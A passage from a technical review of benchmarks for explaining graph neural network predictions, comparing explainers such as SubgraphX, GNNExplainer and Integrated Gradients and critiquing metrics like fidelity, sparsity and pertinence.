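| Dataset | Task | Best on plausibility | Best on fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | detect a 3 × 3 grid | SubgraphX | RG-Explainer |
| Grid-House | decide whether a graph has both a grid and a house | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
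| Stars | count star-shaped motifs | gradients on edges | GNNExplainer |
| House-Color | identify the colour of a house | SubgraphX | SubgraphX |

SubgraphX ranked first overall on both scores, but the same explainer came first on both for only one of the four datasets. Explainers that score edges did better in graph classification, while those that score nodes did better in node classification.

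Longa and colleagues found that GCN was the easiest architecture to explain on average, and that GIN was the hardest on every graph classification dataset except Stars. They suspect this is partly because researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCNs. If so, good results on a GCN are weak evidence of how an explainer will perform on other GNNs.

The results also differed between classes. In Grid-House, positive graphs have both motifs and negative graphs have only one. Plausibility and fidelity rose together on positive graphs, but on negative graphs high plausibility usually came with low fidelity. Longa and colleagues attribute this to "laziness", meaning that the GNN learns to recognise one class and predicts the other by default. This is the bias-term pitfall that Faber and colleagues described.

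The overall rankings do not reflect this failure, because Longa and colleagues kept only the best-scoring class for each combination of dataset, GNN and explainer. SubgraphX's first place is therefore based on how well it explains the easier class.

Results on the Stars dataset raised doubts about its ground truth. Its three classes are graphs with one star, two stars, and three or four stars. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained GNNs only the stars, every GNN predicted "three or four" even for a single star. They conclude that the stars alone are not enough to characterise what the GNNs use. However, isolated stars are out-of-distribution graphs, so the GNNs might still count stars properly in whole graphs. In either case, an explainer that marks exactly the stars will get a poor sufficiency score on the first two classes.

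In the most worrying example, which used a GIN and graphs with two stars, the explainer CAM gave the centre of each star the highest importance, while Integrated Gradients gave it low importance. A user would draw opposite conclusions about the centre from the two explainers, and could not use plausibility or fidelity to choose between them because they scored essentially the same on both.

### A baseline that ignores the GNN

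Amara, Ying and colleagues used their GraphFramEx framework to compare explainers for node classification. On the usual synthetic datasets, personalised PageRank performed best, even though it never runs the GNN. It ranks nodes by how often a walker would visit them if it moved along random edges and regularly jumped back to the target node.

The design of the datasets probably explains this result. Suppose a house is attached to a large random graph by one edge at a bottom corner, and we want to explain the label of the node at the top of the roof. If PageRank's random walker jumps back to the roof node with probability 15% at each step, it spends at least 83% of its time inside the house. It spreads the rest of its time over the large graph, so the five house nodes get the highest scores. The house is also the ground truth, so PageRank finds the right answer without any information about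 the model.

A widely used benchmark has the trivial-explanation pitfall, meaning that a method can score well without using the GNN. An explainer's score on synthetic data is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how well a method that ignores the GNN performs. On graphs with more complex structure and informative node features, gradient methods did best, though no explainer was best on every criterion.

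*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) extended such comparisons to counterfactual explainers, testing four of them alongside seven factual ones. The main weaknesses it found were that explanations are unstable under noise and other variations, and that counterfactual methods struggle to suggest feasible changes. Fidelity and size do not measure feasibility, so a counterfactual that produces an impossible molecule can still score well on both.

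### Training a GNN on the explanations

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take a different approach. They assume that whatever really determines a label continues to do so when the data changes, while accidental correlations may disappear. A GNN that learns to focus on the real cause should then do better on unfamiliar graphs. Their test has four steps:

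1. Divide the dataset into quarters by some property, such as the weight of the molecules, and train a GNN on one quarter.
2. Run an explainer, find the connected pattern that it highlights most often, and mark every occurrence of that pattern in the positive graphs.
3. Train a new GNN on the same quarter, with a penalty if its prediction responds to unmarked nodes.
4. Compare the new GNN with an ordinary one on the other three quarters.

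The explanation-generalization score (EGS) is the relative improvement:

$$\text{EGS}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{guided}-\text{Acc}_{ordinary}}{\text{Acc}_{ordinary}}\times 100\%$$

where both accuracies are balanced, meaning that each class counts equally. If the accuracy on unfamiliar graphs rises from 0.70 to 0.77, for example, the EGS is 10%.

Zhang and colleagues studied eight explainers on two synthetic and two molecular datasets with four kinds of GNN, which required training 11,200 models. To check their idea, they first used the ground truth as the explanation. With GAT as the GNN, all 32 scores in their main table were positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%.

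Those scores are probably too high, because each is the best of the three results on the unfamiliar quarters rather than their average. If the guidance had no effect, and the results were independent and equally likely to be above or below zero, the best of three would still be positive seven times out of eight. We would then expect 28 of the 32 scores to be positive. All 32 are, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but the scores are not a reliable measure of its size.

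The scores for the explainers are harder to use. On the synthetic dataset with triangles as motifs, many explainers scored 0. Their most common pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in the graphs. Marking every occurrence left no unmarked nodes to penalise, so the new GNN was trained in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros come mainly from how the test extracts patterns.

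On MUTAG, most explainers had positive scores, but these were well below the ground truth's. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, had negative scores on two of the four quarters. Scores also depended on the GNN. On the fluoride–carbonyl molecules, even the ground truth had negative scores on two quarters with GIN, so a negative score does not prove that an explanation is wrong.

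EGS also measures something different from the faithfulness scores. In the MixMotif dataset, a GNN can learn to predict the label from the base graph instead of the motif. A faithful explanation of that GNN marks the base graph, and training on it would make a new GNN less accurate on graphs where the base graph no longer correlates with the label. An unfaithful explanation that marks the motif would get a better EGS. The score could help a chemist looking for the cause of a property, but it would lead an auditor checking a biased model to prefer the wrong explanation.

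### AIM and the argument over sparsity

AIM consists of ten metrics. Two measure agreement with ground truth. Five concern explanations of individual predictions: sufficiency, necessity, robustness to changed features, robustness to changed edges, and consistency. The other three concern general patterns that some GNNs learn for the whole dataset. Two of these are called "correctness", which has a different meaning here than in the surveys, and measure whether changing the patterns also changes the explanations of individual predictions. The third measures how much the patterns overlap.

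Most faithfulness scores compare probabilities, which is reasonable when several explainers are applied to one GNN. AIM uses only the predicted class, because probabilities from different GNNs may not be on comparable scales.

The framework deliberately leaves out sparsity. The paper argues that sparsity rewards short explanations whether or not they are faithful, and so may favour ones that omit important features. Sparsity on its own does favour such explanations, since it ranks C, the single motif edge, above A, the complete motif.

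But leaving out size creates the opposite problem. AIM's sufficiency test keeps the explanation's nodes and includes each remaining node with probability 1/2. The necessity test removes the explanation's nodes and samples the others in the same way. The house has five nodes and C covers two of them, so C keeps the prediction in the sufficiency test only if all three missing nodes are included, which has probability 1/8.

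| Explanation | Sufficiency | Necessity | Sparsity (edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the motif) | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B (the whole graph) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (one motif edge) | 0.125 | 1 | 0.95 |

An explainer that always returned the whole graph would also have perfect robustness and consistency. It would therefore get full marks on all five metrics for individual predictions, and only a comparison with ground truth would reveal the problem. The AIM paper expects the necessity metric to keep explanations focused, but the test has the same blind spot for superfluous parts as Fid+. (The paper's formula also allows subgraphs that keep part of the explanation. In that version B's necessity falls only to about 0.97.)

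Reporting sparsity alongside these metrics would expose the problem without requiring anyone to treat smaller explanations as better.

The AIM experiments also show how the choice of explanation size can affect the results. The experiments used the threshold that maximised agreement with the ground truth or, where there was no ground truth, the sum of sufficiency and necessity. The first rule gives optimistic scores, because users with new data cannot tune the threshold this way. The second does not discourage large explanations.

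The paper reports that moving the threshold by 0.1 made no statistically significant difference, but its figures for XGKN, a GNN it introduces, suggest otherwise. On the BAMultiShapes dataset, XGKN's agreement with the ground truth was 0.309 at the chosen threshold and 0.218 and 0.199 at the neighbouring ones. Given the reported spreads over ten splits, a standard t-test gives values of about 2.9 and 3.1, which are above the usual significance cutoff of roughly 2.1.

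In evaluations using AIM, GNNs with interpretable components did not necessarily have better explanations. On BA-2Motifs, an ordinary GIN explained by Integrated Gradients had an overlap of 0.51 with the ground truth, compared with 0.33 for ProtGNN, which classified every graph correctly. ProtGNN did better on sufficiency and necessity than GNNs built on graph kernels, but its explanations were less robust. Rankings also did not always carry over between datasets. For GIN, Integrated Gradients scored 0.50 and GNNExplainer 0.25 on BA-2Motifs, but both scored 0.77 on MUTAG.

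### Compactness measured by its effect

*Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark from July 2026, keeps a size measure but ties it to the model's behaviour. Its effective compactness for edges is the number of edges that must be deleted, in the explainer's order of importance, to change the prediction. The count stops at 100, on the grounds that nobody can make sense of a longer explanation. In the running example, a ranking that starts with any motif edge scores 1, the best result, and a random ranking needs three deletions on average.

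Effective compactness partly answers AIM's objection, because a ranking that puts irrelevant edges first now gets a worse score. But it measures necessity, so a ranking that puts one motif edge first and the other five last also scores 1. The score therefore does not show whether the top-ranked edges are sufficient.

The benchmark's faithfulness score, pertinence, is the share of deletion steps at which following the explainer's ranking has lowered the model's output more than following a random ranking has. The paper treats 0.5 as chance and anything above 0.7 as strong.

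These reference values can mislead because ties count as failures. In the running example, a perfect ranking breaks the motif with its first deletion. A random ranking also does so 30% of the time, and these ties lower the perfect ranking's score to 0.7. A random ranking would average about 0.29. The paper notes that ties can push scores below 0.5, but its recommended thresholds do not adjust for them. Computing the chance level for each dataset is safer.

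The study generated about two million explanations with eight explainers, using GCNs and GATs on ten tasks. The table shows average pertinence for five of the explainers on classification tasks. Deconvolution is a gradient method that suppresses negative signals.

| Explainer | Nodes: features | Nodes: edges | Edges: features | Edges: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
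| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| GraphMASK | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The first word in each column heading refers to what the GNN classifies, and the second to what the explainer ranks. Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients lead in every column, a more consistent result than Longa and colleagues found. GNNExplainer is close behind on features but near the bottom on edges, and the reverse is true of Deconvolution, so a single score combining features and edges would have hidden their strengths.

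The benchmark recommends Input × Gradient as the default, partly because it is about 100 times faster than Integrated Gradients on most tasks. But the comparison excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX, the overall winner in the study by Longa and colleagues. To be included, explainers had to handle several kinds of task, score both edges and features, and have an explicit open-source licence. The benchmark's own software is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

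GraphMASK ranks very differently across studies. Agarwal and colleagues found it the most stable explainer on the credit-default and citation graphs, and Li, Yang and colleagues found that it needed the fewest edges. In *Measuring What Matters*, it has the lowest stability on edges and the worst effective compactness, and the paper advises against using it. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies measured stability and compactness differently. To test stability, Agarwal and colleagues changed the graph, while *Measuring What Matters* reran the explainer on the same graph. For compactness, Li, Yang and colleagues counted the edges needed to preserve the prediction, while *Measuring What Matters* counts the deletions needed to change it.

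GNNExplainer's stability of 0.96 to 0.99 on edges also looks surprisingly high, given that Zhao et al. found that its runs often select different edges. This may be due to the formula, which scales each mask to unit length and subtracts half the distance between the two masks from 1. Two unrelated masks with scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 would have a stability of about 0.92, well above the paper's suggested minimum of 0.8, because all their scores are similar even though their rankings are unrelated. For a user who sees only the top six edges, the share of those edges that two runs have in common would be a more useful measure.

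The paper makes more cautious claims about whether its other results apply to new data. According to the paper, its results on stability and running time should carry over well, but it recommends measuring pertinence and effective compactness again on one's own graphs. It suggests testing 50 to 100 predictions at first and at least 200 before deployment.

### What a paper should report

These works do not agree on a set of scores. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the paper behind GraphXAI, calls for analysis across several dimensions of performance, and the later comparisons support this. Taken together, their recommendations and results suggest that a paper should report:

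- plausibility and faithfulness as separate scores, with the formula for each;
- both sufficiency and necessity, including how the test removes edges, since that choice can change the winner;
- separate results for each dataset, class and type of GNN, and for edges and features;
- the score of a random ranking or another baseline that ignores the GNN;
- how far repeated runs agree on the same graph;
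- the rule that turns scores into a subgraph, and how the results change with a different threshold.

Researchers still disagree about whether to include an explanation's size in the evaluation. AIM leaves it out, while ten of the 19 earlier papers measured sparsity and *Measuring What Matters* uses its own size measure. But reporting the number of edges alongside the other scores takes almost no extra work.
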